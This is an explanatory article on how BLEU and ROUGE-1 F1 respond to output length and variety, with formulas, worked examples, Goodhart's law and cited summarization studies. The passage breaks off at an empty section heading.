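# Why BLEU and ROUGE scores fall when generated text becomes longer or more varied

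## What do BLEU and ROUGE measure, and where does Goodhart's law come in?

BLEU and ROUGE are automatic scores for computer-generated text, most often translations or summaries. Both compare the output with a reference, which is a text that a person has written for the same input or that the evaluator trusts for some other reason. The more words and phrases the output shares with the reference, the higher the score. Developers like these scores because they cost almost nothing and are faster than human evaluation. Lin (2004) estimated in *ROUGE* that judging summaries by hand for one large shared evaluation, even on a few simple questions, would take more than 3,000 hours.

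BLEU and ROUGE scores sometimes fall even though readers prefer the new text. Suppose a team changes its system, and the new version writes longer and more varied text. Readers prefer it to the old version, but BLEU and ROUGE-1 F1, a widely used variant of ROUGE, both drop. The team then has to work out whether the text has improved in a way the scores don't measure, or has a new fault that the readers overlooked.

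*How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) reports ROUGE F1 scores for four summarizers at a range of lengths. Beyond about 100 words, none scored better than it had with shorter summaries. In a small rating experiment on other news articles, people generally favoured the systems that wrote more. But those summaries averaged only 31 to 79 words, depending on the system, so the raters were mostly judging texts shorter than the point where F1 begins to fall. Together, the results suggest that ROUGE F1 may penalise longer summaries that readers prefer, but they don't show the scores and readers' ratings diverging on the same text.

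### How BLEU works

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. A single word is a unigram and a pair of neighbouring words is a bigram. Take this reference and this output, ignoring capital letters:

> Reference: the council approved the new bridge on Monday
>
> Output: on Monday the council backed the bridge

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Plain precision has an obvious hole. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, illustrated it with a "translation" that consists of the word "the" seven times. One of their references is "The cat is on the mat", so every word of the output occurs in the reference and plain precision is a perfect 7/7. Their remedy was to count each n-gram at most as often as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, which brings the result down to 2/7. This is clipped precision. (With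 several references, the cap is the highest count in any single one of them.)

In the council example, every output word except "backed" occurs in the reference. "The" appears twice in both sentences, so clipping changes nothing, and clipped unigram precision is 6/7. Two of the output's six bigrams, "on Monday" and "the council", occur in the reference, so clipped bigram precision is 2/6. Papineni and colleagues took unigram matches as a sign that a translation conveys the right content, and longer matches as a sign that it reads fluently.

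Precision alone would also favour very short outputs. The two-word output "of the" scores 2/2 on unigrams and 1/1 on bigrams against any reference that happens to contain that phrase. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, a factor that lowers the score of output shorter than the reference. If c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference, the brevity penalty (BP) is:

> BP = 1 if c is greater than r
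>
> BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c is less than or equal to r

When the two lengths are equal, the exponent is zero and BP is again 1. With several references, r is the length of the reference closest in length to the output. BLEU has no matching penalty for output that is too long, because Papineni and colleagues reasoned that surplus words already lower precision.

The full score multiplies the brevity penalty by the geometric mean of four clipped precisions, for n-grams of one to four words:

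> BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU uses a geometric mean because precision falls steeply as n grows, roughly exponentially in the data that Papineni and colleagues examined, so the large unigram figure would dominate an ordinary average. They used n-grams of up to four words because that gave the best agreement with human judges, although a limit of three or five did about as well. The resulting score lies between 0 and 1, and many papers report it multiplied by 100.

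The council example shows why the full BLEU score is unsuitable for one short sentence. The output shares no run of three words with the reference, so p₃ and p₄ are zero. That makes the geometric mean zero, and a decent paraphrase would get a BLEU of 0. Papineni and colleagues designed the score for a whole test set, where the evaluator adds up the matches over all sentences before dividing and a zero is very rare. For illustration, the calculation here uses only unigrams and bigrams. The output has seven words and the reference eight, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 8/7), or 0.87. The geometric mean of the two precisions, 6/7 and 2/6, is 0.53. Multiplying this by the brevity penalty gives a score of 0.46.

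### How ROUGE-1 works

ROUGE is a family of scores. ROUGE-2 counts bigrams, for instance, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-1 is the simplest member and counts single words. Write m for the number of matching words, clipped in the same way as for BLEU. Then:

> ROUGE-1 precision = m / c
>
> ROUGE-1 recall = m / r
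>
> ROUGE-1 F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2m / (c + r)

Precision is the share of the output that occurs in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference that occurs in the output. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two, so excellent precision cannot make up for very poor recall. Substituting m/c for precision and m/r for recall gives the last form of the equation, which shows the effect of length most clearly. Extra words always increase the denominator, but they increase the numerator only when they add matches.

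| Quantity for the council example | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped unigram precision | 6/7 | 0.86 |
| Clipped bigram precision | 2/6 | 0.33 |
| Brevity penalty | e^(1 − 8/7) | 0.87 |
| BLEU, unigrams and bigrams only | 0.87 × √(6/7 × 2/6) | 0.46 |
| ROUGE-1 precision | 6/7 | 0.86 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 6/8 | 0.75 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 12/15 | 0.80 |

ROUGE-1 is much higher than BLEU here because it ignores word order. Shuffling the seven output words into nonsense would leave the F1 at 0.80. The gap between 0.46 and 0.80 therefore doesn't measure a difference in quality. Each score is useful only for comparing outputs scored with the same formula against the same references.

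### The original purpose of each score

Papineni and colleagues at IBM built BLEU for machine translation developers, who needed to see the effect of each day's changes and could not wait weeks or months for human evaluation. They tested it on five sets of English translations of Chinese news. Three came from commercial systems, one from a native English speaker, and one from a person who was a native speaker of neither language. Ten native English speakers rated a sample for fluency and readability, and BLEU, with two references per sentence, correlated with their ratings at 0.99. Its correlation with the ratings of ten native Chinese speakers was 0.96.

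Those correlations are very high, but they rest on five data points that differed a great deal. BLEU scores ranged from 0.05 for the worst system to 0.26 for the better human. Two of the commercial systems scored close together, at 0.083 and 0.093, and BLEU ranked them in the same order as the judges did. Still, the test mostly showed that BLEU could distinguish poor machine translation from human work in 2002. It did not compare two good systems where one wrote more freely than the other.

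The same human translator scored 0.35 on BLEU against four references and 0.26 against two, because each added reference offers more chances of a match. Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU lowers the score of a good phrase if no reference uses it. They proposed using references by several translators with different styles, so that these losses would affect all systems equally and cancel out in a comparison. When they tried a single reference, picked at random from the four for each of 40 news stories, the five systems kept their order. They concluded that one reference per text may be enough if the test set is large and the references do not all come from the same translator.

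ROUGE was developed under a different restriction, a prescribed summary length. Lin tested it on data from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of shared evaluations in which many research groups summarized the same news documents. Every DUC task prescribed a length, from about 10 words to 400. Recall is a sensible measure when length is fixed, because a system can't raise its score by writing more. Lin therefore defined ROUGE-N, the n-gram version, as recall alone. His formulas for other versions, such as ROUGE-L, combine precision and recall, but for DUC they weighted recall so heavily that precision no longer affected the scores.

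How well ROUGE-1 agreed with human judgments depended on the task. For 100-word summaries of single documents, with one reference each, the correlation was 0.98 on the 2002 data and 0.76 on the 2001 data. For 100-word summaries of multiple documents, it was as low as 0.48 in 2001. Lin suspected that the multi-document correlations were unstable because few summaries were judged, about 30 per system in some years. DUC's judges scored content coverage by comparing each output with a human-written summary and estimating how much of the human summary's content it contained. ROUGE recall measures a similar overlap more crudely, so a good correlation with these scores is weaker evidence about whether readers would find a summary clear, concise or pleasant to read.

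### How one reference and free length became normal

Summarization researchers dropped both safeguards, the fixed length and the multiple references, when they adopted neural networks. Sun and colleagues date the end of the fixed length to 2015. Before then, researchers compared summarizers at the same length and reported recall, often after truncating every summary at the limit. The neural systems that followed mostly determined the length of their own summaries.

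Recall is unsuitable when summary length isn't fixed, because a system can raise it just by writing more. Nallapati and colleagues (2016) made this point in *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* and recommended F1 over the full length of the summary. F1 "can penalize longer summaries" without requiring a length limit that would differ between collections of texts. According to Sun and colleagues, the rest of the field adopted it without further discussion. ROUGE-1 F1 is a later adaptation, since ROUGE's inventor had tested the score mainly as recall, on summaries of prescribed length.

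The same 2016 work also helps explain the use of a single reference. The DUC collections for 2003 and 2004 had several human summaries per story but only 624 and 500 documents, far too few to train a neural network. Nallapati and colleagues built a much larger collection from CNN and Daily Mail articles, using the bullet points published with each story as its summary. The collection had 286,817 training pairs and 11,487 test pairs, but each article had only one reference, averaging about 53 words and written in the style the site's editors favoured.

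F1 does not control for length in this setting. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) compared recent summarizers on the CNN and Daily Mail test set and found that GSum and GLOBAL had very similar ROUGE-1 F1 scores, although GSum's summaries were around 40% longer. All the systems compared wrote longer summaries than the references. Some users would want the longer summaries and others the shorter ones, but F1 scores would not help either group choose.

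Researchers also began using BLEU and ROUGE for tasks the metrics were not designed for. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2023), a survey of evaluation practice, calls them the most popular metrics for generated text. It argues that a handful of references cannot cover the range of good outputs, and that comparing outputs with references becomes less reliable as tasks become more open-ended. It also cites Ehud Reiter's 2018 review of the evidence on BLEU. Reiter found BLEU useful for diagnosing machine translation systems during development, but advised against using it for other tasks or for single passages.

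BLEU is still used to evaluate text very different from translated news. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained AI systems to write peer reviews of scientific papers and replies to such reviews, and they list BLEU among the existing ways of evaluating this kind of text. They rejected it as too superficial for technical writing and instead used a neural model to compare the meaning of each output with what human experts had written. Two competent reviewers can each write a page about the same paper and share hardly any four-word phrases.

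### Measures of diversity and human judgement

"More varied" can refer to lexical diversity or output diversity. Lexical diversity is how varied the vocabulary is within a text or a set of texts. Output diversity is how much a system's outputs for the same input differ from one another. A system that uses a rich vocabulary but gives the same answer every time a question is repeated has high lexical diversity and zero output diversity.

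Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a text or set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams. The reference about the council has eight words, seven of them different, so its distinct-1 is 7/8. Long texts repeat common words, so distinct-n tends to fall as text grows, even if the writing is no duller. Comparisons are therefore fair only between samples of about the same size. To calculate self-BLEU, the evaluator collects several outputs for one input, scores each with BLEU using the others as references, and averages the results. Lower self-BLEU means more diverse outputs.

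None of these numbers measures whether the text is good, so researchers ask people to judge it. The two most relevant methods here are preference votes and Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). In a preference vote, a reader sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one, and a system's score is the share of votes it wins. MQM comes from translation and takes more work. Professional translators mark every error in a text and weight it by type and severity, and the weights add up to a score in which lower is better.

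Length also complicates human judgement. Sun and colleagues point out that when raters favour a system with longer summaries, nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether that system selects important content better or just has room for more of it. Even so, raters' preferences are much closer to what a developer cares about than a count of shared words is.

### Goodhart's law

BLEU and ROUGE are proxies for whether readers find a text accurate, clear and useful, which is harder to measure. A proxy is worth using only while it rises and falls with what it stands for, and Goodhart's law is the best-known warning that this relationship may not last.

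Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how the amount of money people hold depends on incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable for both a narrow definition of money and a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits, and the Bank preferred the broad one as its main gauge. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money but held for narrow money. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled that much the same happened in other developed countries, and that the relationship almost always failed worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

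Goodhart stated his law as a joke in a footnote to a paper for a 1975 conference in Australia. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the usual wording, that a regularity economists have found in their data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now know the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an article about the auditing of British universities, in which she credited the idea to Keith Hoskin. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four kinds of Goodhart effect.

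Steele points out that the regularities Goodhart had in mind were real but depended on the institutions in place when economists collected the data. Goodhart himself attributed much of their breakdown to new British rules that had encouraged banks to compete for deposits with higher interest rates. The correlations behind BLEU and ROUGE were also real, but they came from particular conditions: translations of very unequal quality for BLEU and summaries of prescribed length for ROUGE. Systems that write fluent, unpredictable prose of any length no longer meet those conditions.

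A proxy can diverge from its goal in two ways. The proxy can rise while the goal stays the same or gets worse. For example, a team trains its summarizer to raise ROUGE and the score goes up, but readers like the summaries no better than before. Strathern's sentence describes this case. The goal can also improve while the proxy falls, as when a system begins to write longer and more varied text that pleases readers but lowers its BLEU score. In both cases the score no longer correlates with quality, so a developer can't use it to judge the quality of the text.

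A falling score on better text is not strictly a case of Goodhart's law, because BLEU can miss an improvement even when nobody is aiming at it. This can happen when the system moves into a kind of writing where BLEU's old correlation with human judgments does not hold. Goodhart's law applies if the team then keeps only the changes that raise BLEU, which makes BLEU a target and leads the team to discard the better version. If the team follows this rule for long enough, its system will produce text that stays close to the references in length and wording, regardless of what readers would have preferred.

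The longer text may also be worse. It may ramble, repeat itself or include false statements. In that case the proxy and the goal have fallen together, and the metric is working as intended. A two-point drop in BLEU is not enough to tell whether the text got worse or the metric penalized text that readers prefer.

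## How does adding words change each score?

The system in the council example wrote "on Monday the council backed the bridge", which has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.80. If it adds "after a long debate", none of the four new words occurs in the reference, and F1 drops to 12/19, or 0.63. If it instead adds only "new" before "bridge", that word does occur in the reference, and F1 rises to 14/16, or 0.88. The change in F1 depends only on how many words are added and how many of them match the reference. It doesn't depend on whether the debate really was long or whether a reader would want to know.

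### The match rate that ROUGE-1 requires

With m matching words, an output of c words and a reference of r words, ROUGE-1 F1 is 2m/(c + r). Now add one word that has a chance q of matching. The output grows to c + 1 words, the reference stays the same, and the expected number of matches is m + q. The expected score rises if

> 2(m + q) / (c + r + 1) > 2m / (c + r)

The inequality simplifies to q > m/(c + r), where the right-hand side is half the current F1. So an added word raises expected F1 only if its chance of matching exceeds F1/2.

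The same rule holds for a block of added words. If a fraction q of them match the reference, each word adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2q to the numerator, so the new score is a weighted average of the old F1 and 2q. The score rises if 2q is above the old F1 and falls if it is below.

If a reference and an output each have 50 words, and 20 of the output's words match, F1 is 40/100, or 0.40, so the required match rate is 0.20. The table shows what happens when the system adds 50 more words.

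| Match rate of the 50 added words | Matches in total | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the addition) | 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

If the added words match at a rate of 0.20, half the rate of the original words, doubling the output's length leaves F1 unchanged. Precision falls by a quarter and recall rises by half, so a developer who looks only at F1 would miss both changes.

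The match rate needed to raise the score is higher when the output is already good. Adding a sentence whose words match at a rate of 0.15 raises the score of a summary with an F1 of 0.20 but lowers that of a summary with an F1 of 0.40. Extra words therefore tend to lower a strong system's score more than a weak one's.

### The same rule for classifiers

Machine learning researchers know this rule from classification, where a classifier decides which items in a collection have some property, such as which articles are about a given disease. F1 is a common score for these decisions. Matching words correspond to the items the classifier correctly selects, output words missing from the reference to its false alarms, and reference words missing from the output to the items it misses. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if the classifier's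 probabilities are accurate, it maximises F1 by selecting every item whose probability is at least half the best F1 it can reach. Their proof compares F1 with and without a small group of items, just as the comparison above does for one word.

Lipton and colleagues also considered an uninformative classifier, which gives every item the same probability b of having the property. If a is the number of items that really have the property and c is the number selected, expected F1 is 2bc/(a + c). This increases with c however small b is, so selecting every item maximises expected F1. They saw a version of this in practice when they assigned subject terms to biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. They set the cut-off for each term to maximise F1 averaged over all terms, and the system attached several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.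 The cut-off was a probability of 0.458 for "Humans", which the system predicted well, and about 0.0002 for "Platypus".

Length alone doesn't lower ROUGE-1 F1. If every word matched at the same rate p, an output of c words and a reference of r words would give an F1 of 2pc/(c + r), which keeps rising as the output grows. F1 falls only when later words match much less often than earlier ones. That has to happen eventually, because the reference has only r words to match. At a steady rate of 0.40, an output would match every word of a 50-word reference after 125 words, with an F1 of 0.57, and every further word would lower the score. For real summaries, F1 probably starts to fall much sooner, because a sensible summarizer puts the most important content first, and the reference is most likely to share that content.

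### The highest F1 a long output can reach

An output that is longer than the reference can match at most r words. Its F1 therefore cannot exceed 2r/(c + r). In terms of the length ratio L, which is c/r, the ceiling is

> highest possible ROUGE-1 F1 = 2 / (1 + L)

An output twice as long as the reference scores at most 0.67, even if it contains every word of the reference. The maximum falls to 0.50 at three times the length and 0.40 at four times. A 200-word summary that includes the whole 50-word reference therefore scores no better than the 50-word summary in the table, which contains 20 of those 50 words.

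The F1 of a short output is also limited, because an output of c words can't match more than c words in the reference. An output half as long as the reference can score at most 0.67, the same as one twice as long, even if readers prefer one to the other.

The ceiling matters most when references are short. The CNN and Daily Mail bullet points average about 53 words, so a perfectly accurate 150-word summary scored against them can reach at most about 0.52.

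### BLEU when the output is longer than the reference

Above reference length the brevity penalty is 1, so only BLEU's four precisions can change. To keep the algebra simple, treat the number of bigrams, three-word runs and four-word runs in a text as equal to its number of words. Write pₙ for the existing text's precision at n-gram length n and qₙ for the match rate of the added text. If the added text makes up a share s of the new, longer output, then

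> new pₙ = (1 − s) × pₙ + s × qₙ

The addition multiplies each precision by 1 − s + s × (qₙ/pₙ), and BLEU by the geometric mean of these four factors. The ratio qₙ/pₙ compares the new text's precision with the old text's at each n-gram length. For a small addition, BLEU rises if the four ratios average more than 1. For a large addition, the average must still exceed 1, but that may not be enough, because a geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average unless all four factors are equal.

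BLEU depends on the proportional change in each precision, so phrase matches affect it heavily. Suppose the existing text has precisions of 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 for sequences of one to four words, which gives a BLEU of 0.245. The system then adds text whose single words match just as well, at 0.60, but whose longer sequences match at 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04. These precisions are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 times the old ones, an average of 0.7. If the new text makes up a tenth of the output, BLEU falls by about 3%, to 0.238, because the added sentences put the reference's words in different phrases.

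If the added text has no matches and doubles the length, every precision halves and so does BLEU. ROUGE-1 F1 falls less because half of its original denominator was the length of the reference, which doesn't change. In the example with 20 matches, it falls from 40/100 to 40/150, or from 0.40 to 0.27, a loss of a third. An output twice as long as the reference can score at most about 0.50 on BLEU and 0.67 on ROUGE-1 F1, even if it contains the reference word for word.

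### BLEU when the output is shorter than the reference

When an output is shorter than the reference, adding even useless words can raise its BLEU score, because the brevity penalty depends on length, not on which words the output contains. BLEU uses this penalty in place of ordinary recall, which is awkward with several references because each may translate the same source word differently and a good translation uses only one of the options. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002), a companion to the paper that introduced BLEU, describes the penalty as a "recall on length". *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms* (Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues) compares the penalty's length ratio to a recall score in which every word counts as a match.

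Suppose the reference has 50 words and the output has 40, and the system adds ten words that match nothing. The brevity penalty rises from e^(1 − 50/40), or 0.78, to 1. Each precision falls by a fifth, because the same number of matches is spread over 50 words instead of 40. BLEU therefore rises by about 3% (0.80/0.78). The same padding lowers ROUGE-1 F1 by a tenth, because the combined length of the output and reference grows from 90 to 100 words while the number of matches stays the same.

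This isn't a quirk of the chosen numbers. With a fixed set of matches, each precision is proportional to 1/c, so BLEU is proportional to e^(1 − r/c)/c. The slope of its logarithm with respect to c is

> r/c² − 1/c = (r − c)/c²

which is positive as long as c is smaller than r. Unmatched padding thus keeps raising BLEU until the output is as long as the reference. The gain is largest for very short outputs. Going from 25 words to 50 raises BLEU by 36%, while going from 45 to 50 raises it by only about 0.6%. Words that match as well as the existing text bring much more, of course. In the 40-word example they would raise BLEU by 28%.

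When the output is just shorter than the reference, an added word can match nothing without lowering BLEU. As soon as the output is longer than the reference, BLEU falls unless the new text matches as well as the old text.

*Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2012) reports results that allow a rough check of the formulas. The paper tests several adjustments to Arabic–English translation systems that changed output length. One adjustment raised the length ratio from 0.945 to 0.982, and BLEU, multiplied by 100, rose from 26.45 to 27.10, or 2.5%. This is between the rises the formulas predict, which are 0.1% if none of the extra words match and 4% if they match as well as the rest. A different adjustment, on another test set with one reference per sentence, raised the ratio from 0.965 to 1.035. BLEU fell from 26.34 to 25.63, or 2.7%, close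 to the 3.3% fall predicted if none of the extra words match. The adjustments also changed which words the systems chose, so the agreement may be partly luck.

### When ROUGE-1 rises and BLEU falls

The two scores have different requirements, so the same added words can raise one and lower the other. The table assumes that the ratio of the added text's match rate to the existing text's is the same for longer n-grams as for single words. "Precision" is the unigram precision before the addition.

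| Length of the output | Match rate of the added words | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter than the reference | Below F1/2 | Falls | Rises |
| Shorter than the reference | Above F1/2 | Rises | Rises |
| Longer than the reference | Below F1/2 | Falls | Falls |
| Longer than the reference | Between F1/2 and precision | Rises | Falls |
| Longer than the reference | Above precision | Rises | Rises |

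In the running example, suppose we add fifty words that match the reference at a rate of 0.30. That rate is above half of F1 (0.20), so ROUGE-1 F1 rises by a sixth, from 0.40 to 0.47. It is also below precision (0.40), so BLEU falls by an eighth. Whether a team keeps the added words could therefore depend on which score it reports.

The band between F1/2 and precision gets narrower as the output grows. F1/2 equals precision multiplied by c/(c + r), where c is the output length and r is the reference length. The band therefore starts at half of precision when the output is as long as the reference, at two-thirds when it is twice as long, and at four-fifths when it is four times as long. For very long outputs, added words must match the reference at nearly the same rate to raise either score.

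The band's upper limit is probably higher in real text, because added sentences on the same subject will repeat many of the reference's common words but are less likely to repeat its four-word phrases. BLEU can then fall even though the new text's single words match as well as the old ones, as in the example with precisions of 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

### What this simple model leaves out

In the model, added words have a fixed chance of matching, but clipping lowers that chance as the output uses up the reference's words. The first few added sentences may match well just because they contain common words, and later ones of the same quality will match less. In the running example, only 30 reference words are left to match after the first 50 words of output, so the next 50 can match at a rate of at most 0.60. At that rate, F1 would be 0.67, the maximum for an output twice as long as the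 reference.

Treating all n-gram counts as equal to the word count also slightly overstates the benefit of padding. A single sentence of 40 words has only 37 four-word runs, so adding ten unmatched words lowers the four-word precision by slightly more than a fifth. With exact counts, padding raises the score in the example by about 2% instead of 3%, and the last two words added before the text reaches reference length no longer raise it.

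Smoothing changes the result more. To avoid zero scores for single sentences, researchers often use a version called BLEU+1, which adds 1 to the number of matches and to the number of n-grams at each length. A precision p over h n-grams then becomes

> p + (1 − p)/(h + 1)

The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the output grows. For example, a four-word precision of 0.10 becomes about 0.21 in a ten-word output and 0.15 in a twenty-word one. Once the output is longer than the reference, adding text that matches at the same rate therefore lowers the smoothed score but leaves ordinary BLEU unchanged. Nakov and colleagues also pointed out that the extra match implies a slightly longer reference, but the brevity penalty still uses the old reference length, so short outputs are penalized relatively less. When they added one word to the reference length as well, the length ratio on one set of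 tuning data rose from 0.952 to 0.991.

The formulas also describe one text, whereas evaluators score hundreds or thousands. ROUGE F1 is usually an average of the scores of individual texts, each with its own required match rate. If one summary has an F1 of 0.20 and another 0.60, adding words that match at 0.20 to both will raise the first score and lower the second. Inserting average precision and average recall into the F1 formula doesn't solve this, because the result is usually higher than the true average F1 and never lower. For example, in a student report, *An Enhanced MeanSum Method For Generating Hotel Multi-Review Summarizations*, Geng (2020) compared automatic summaries with the hotel reviews they were based on. In one series of models, the longest summaries were more than 50% longer than the shortest. They had slightly higher average recall (0.238 against 0.227) but lower average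 precision (0.453 against 0.536). The F1 formula turns these averages into 0.31 for the long summaries and 0.32 for the short ones. The actual average F1 scores were 0.258 and 0.276, so the long summaries scored further below the short ones than the averages suggest.

Chiang and colleagues point out that because BLEU pools the whole test set, a translation system has a best total number of words, which it can distribute among the sentences in any way. Extra words in one text can therefore make up for missing words in another. They found an example in three Arabic–English systems, one specialised in news, one in weblogs, and one tuned on a mixture of the two.

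| Test texts | BLEU × 100, specialised systems | BLEU × 100, mixed system | Length ratio, specialised | Length ratio, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 51.1 | 47.9 | 0.98 | 1.14 |
| Weblogs | 16.8 | 16.3 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Both together | 30.4 | 31.5 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The mixed system scored lower than the specialised systems on news and weblogs separately, but higher on the two combined. Its output was too long for the news texts, where its words matched the references well, and too short for the weblogs, where they matched badly, but the brevity penalty depended only on total length. Chiang and colleagues proposed a stricter penalty that counts each sentence's length only up to the length of its reference, so extra words in one sentence can't make up for missing words in another. After they retuned the systems for this version of BLEU, the specialised systems scored higher on news, weblogs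 and the combined set.

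## At what length do the scores peak in practice?

Adding words raises ROUGE-1 F1 only while the fraction of added words that match the reference is more than half the current score. This rule doesn't give the length at which F1 peaks, because that fraction falls faster in some texts than in others. To find the peak, researchers have to generate text at many lengths with the same system and score the results.

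### News summaries

Sun and colleagues did this with four summarizers on the CNN and Daily Mail test set, where the references average about 53 words. Three copy whole sentences from the article until they reach a word limit, which Sun and colleagues varied from 50 to 300 words. Lead starts at the top of the article, Random picks sentences by chance, and TextRank gives priority to sentences that resemble many others in the article. The fourth, Pointer-Generator, is a neural network that generates its own sentences and can also copy words from the article. Limited computing resources kept its summaries to about 150 words.

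As the summaries grew longer, recall rose for every system and precision fell. F1 rose steeply at first, peaked by about 100 words and then declined slowly. The ROUGE-2 curves had the same shape. The 16 systems that Sun and colleagues then compared wrote summaries averaging 43 to 85 words, lengths mostly on the rising part of the curve. Researchers had adopted F1 because it can penalise long summaries, but at the lengths their systems produced, it tended to rise as summaries got longer.

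Random, which selects sentences without regard to their content, shows how large this reward is. Its ROUGE-1 F1 rose from 0.245 at 43 words to 0.296 at 85 words. If we treat these averages as the scores of a single text with a 53-word reference, the 42 extra words matched at a rate of about 0.21, and Random needed a rate of only 0.12 to 0.15 to improve. A higher-scoring system gains less from added length because its extra words must match at a higher rate. Lead, a standard baseline that takes the first three sentences of each article, averages 85 words and scores 0.401, so further words must match at a rate above about 0.20 to raise its score. Random's extra sentences matched at about that rate, which helps explain why Lead's curve turns down soon after 85 words.

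Longer summaries might also score higher because they are better. Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, controlled for this by shuffling summaries among articles, so that each summary was scored against the reference for a different article. They used three neural summarizers and compared only cases with similar article and reference lengths. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, a rise of 10 percentiles in summary length increased the expected ROUGE-1 score by 0.72 points out of 100 with the correct references and by 0.46 points with the wrong ones. BLEU rose by 0.39 points with the correct references and by only 0.01 with the wrong ones. Common words such as "the" and "said" match even in the wrong reference, but four-word phrases rarely do.

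Comparing meanings instead of words doesn't entirely solve the problem. Sun and colleagues used five methods to convert texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and measured how similar Lead's summaries were to the references. With all five methods, similarity rose with summary length up to about 100 words. Beyond that, it fell slightly with one method and levelled off with the others. An embedding score might therefore penalise a very long summary less, but it would still be higher for an 80-word summary than for a 50-word one.

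### Correcting for length

Random's score depends on length and not on skill, so Sun and colleagues divided each system's F1 by the F1 of Random at the same average length. A normalised score of 1.35 means the system scored 35% higher than randomly chosen sentences would have. The table shows five of their 16 systems.

| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 F1 | Random's F1 at that length | Normalised score |
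|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent model, compressed sentences | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 |
| Bottom-up | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.517 |
| Pointer-Generator with coverage | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.403 |
| Latent model, whole sentences | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 |
| First three sentences | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 |

Many neural summarizers of the time scored lower than a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. One of them was Pointer-Generator with coverage, a version trained to avoid repeating itself. Its summaries were 23 words shorter than the baseline's, and it scored higher than the baseline once Sun and colleagues normalised the scores for length.

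The two latent models show a larger reversal. One selects whole sentences from the article, and the other also shortens them. Shortening lowers plain F1 from 0.409 to 0.362 but improves the normalised score, on which the model that shortens ranks third of the 16. A team that looked only at F1 would probably have abandoned shortening. Not every ranking depends on length, though. Bottom-up and a variant of it took the top two places on both scores.

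Normalisation probably overcorrects somewhat. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a system with short summaries can more easily beat its random baseline by a wide margin. Against a 53-word reference, the highest possible F1 for a 43-word summary is about 3.7 times Random's score, but for an 85-word summary it is only about 2.6 times. If the summary were as long as the article, every system that copies sentences would score the same as Random. So some of the compressed model's lead may come from normalisation.

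Guo and Vosoughi tested whether normalisation brings automatic rankings of summarizers closer to a human ranking. The human ranking ordered 14 summarizers by people's ratings of how coherent their summaries of 100 articles were. The test covered 14 automatic scores, including BLEU and several kinds of ROUGE, and normalisation made the agreement worse for five of them. This test is somewhat unfair, because coherence is about how well the parts of a summary fit together, while Sun and colleagues designed the normalisation for comparing choices of content.

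Guo and Vosoughi's correction estimates how much of a score is due to length and subtracts part of that amount. It worked best when they subtracted only a quarter, although they found this fraction by trying nine values on the same ratings. If this result holds elsewhere, it suggests that longer summaries often score higher partly because they are better, and that subtracting the whole effect of length would also remove part of the score that reflects quality.

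### Headlines

The same pattern appears in much shorter texts. Schumann, Mou and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction*, studied systems that turn the first sentence of a news article into a headline. The sentences average about 30 words and the reference headlines about 8, so the usual baseline copies the first eight words of the sentence. When Schumann and colleagues varied the number of copied words, ROUGE F1 peaked at about 18 words, where ROUGE-1 was 4.2 points higher on a 100-point scale than at eight words.

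An 18-word "headline" is the first 18 words of the original sentence, more than half of it, and few editors would print it. The baseline gained 4.2 points by shortening the sentence less, so extra length can raise the score of worse text as well as lower the score of better text. The systems researchers were comparing on this task wrote between 9 and 15 words on average, so some of the reported progress may have come from longer output.

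Schumann and colleagues recommend reporting average length and comparing systems only within the same length bracket. This avoids the overcorrection that dividing by a random baseline can cause. But systems in different brackets can't be compared at all, including the old and new versions of a system that has started to write more.

In both experiments, F1 peaked at very roughly twice the length of the reference. This ratio may not hold for other texts or systems, because the evidence comes from two collections of news, mostly from systems that copy the source, and news stories put their main facts first. In a text that has its conclusion at the end, later sentences might match the reference better than earlier ones.

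### Similar scores at different lengths

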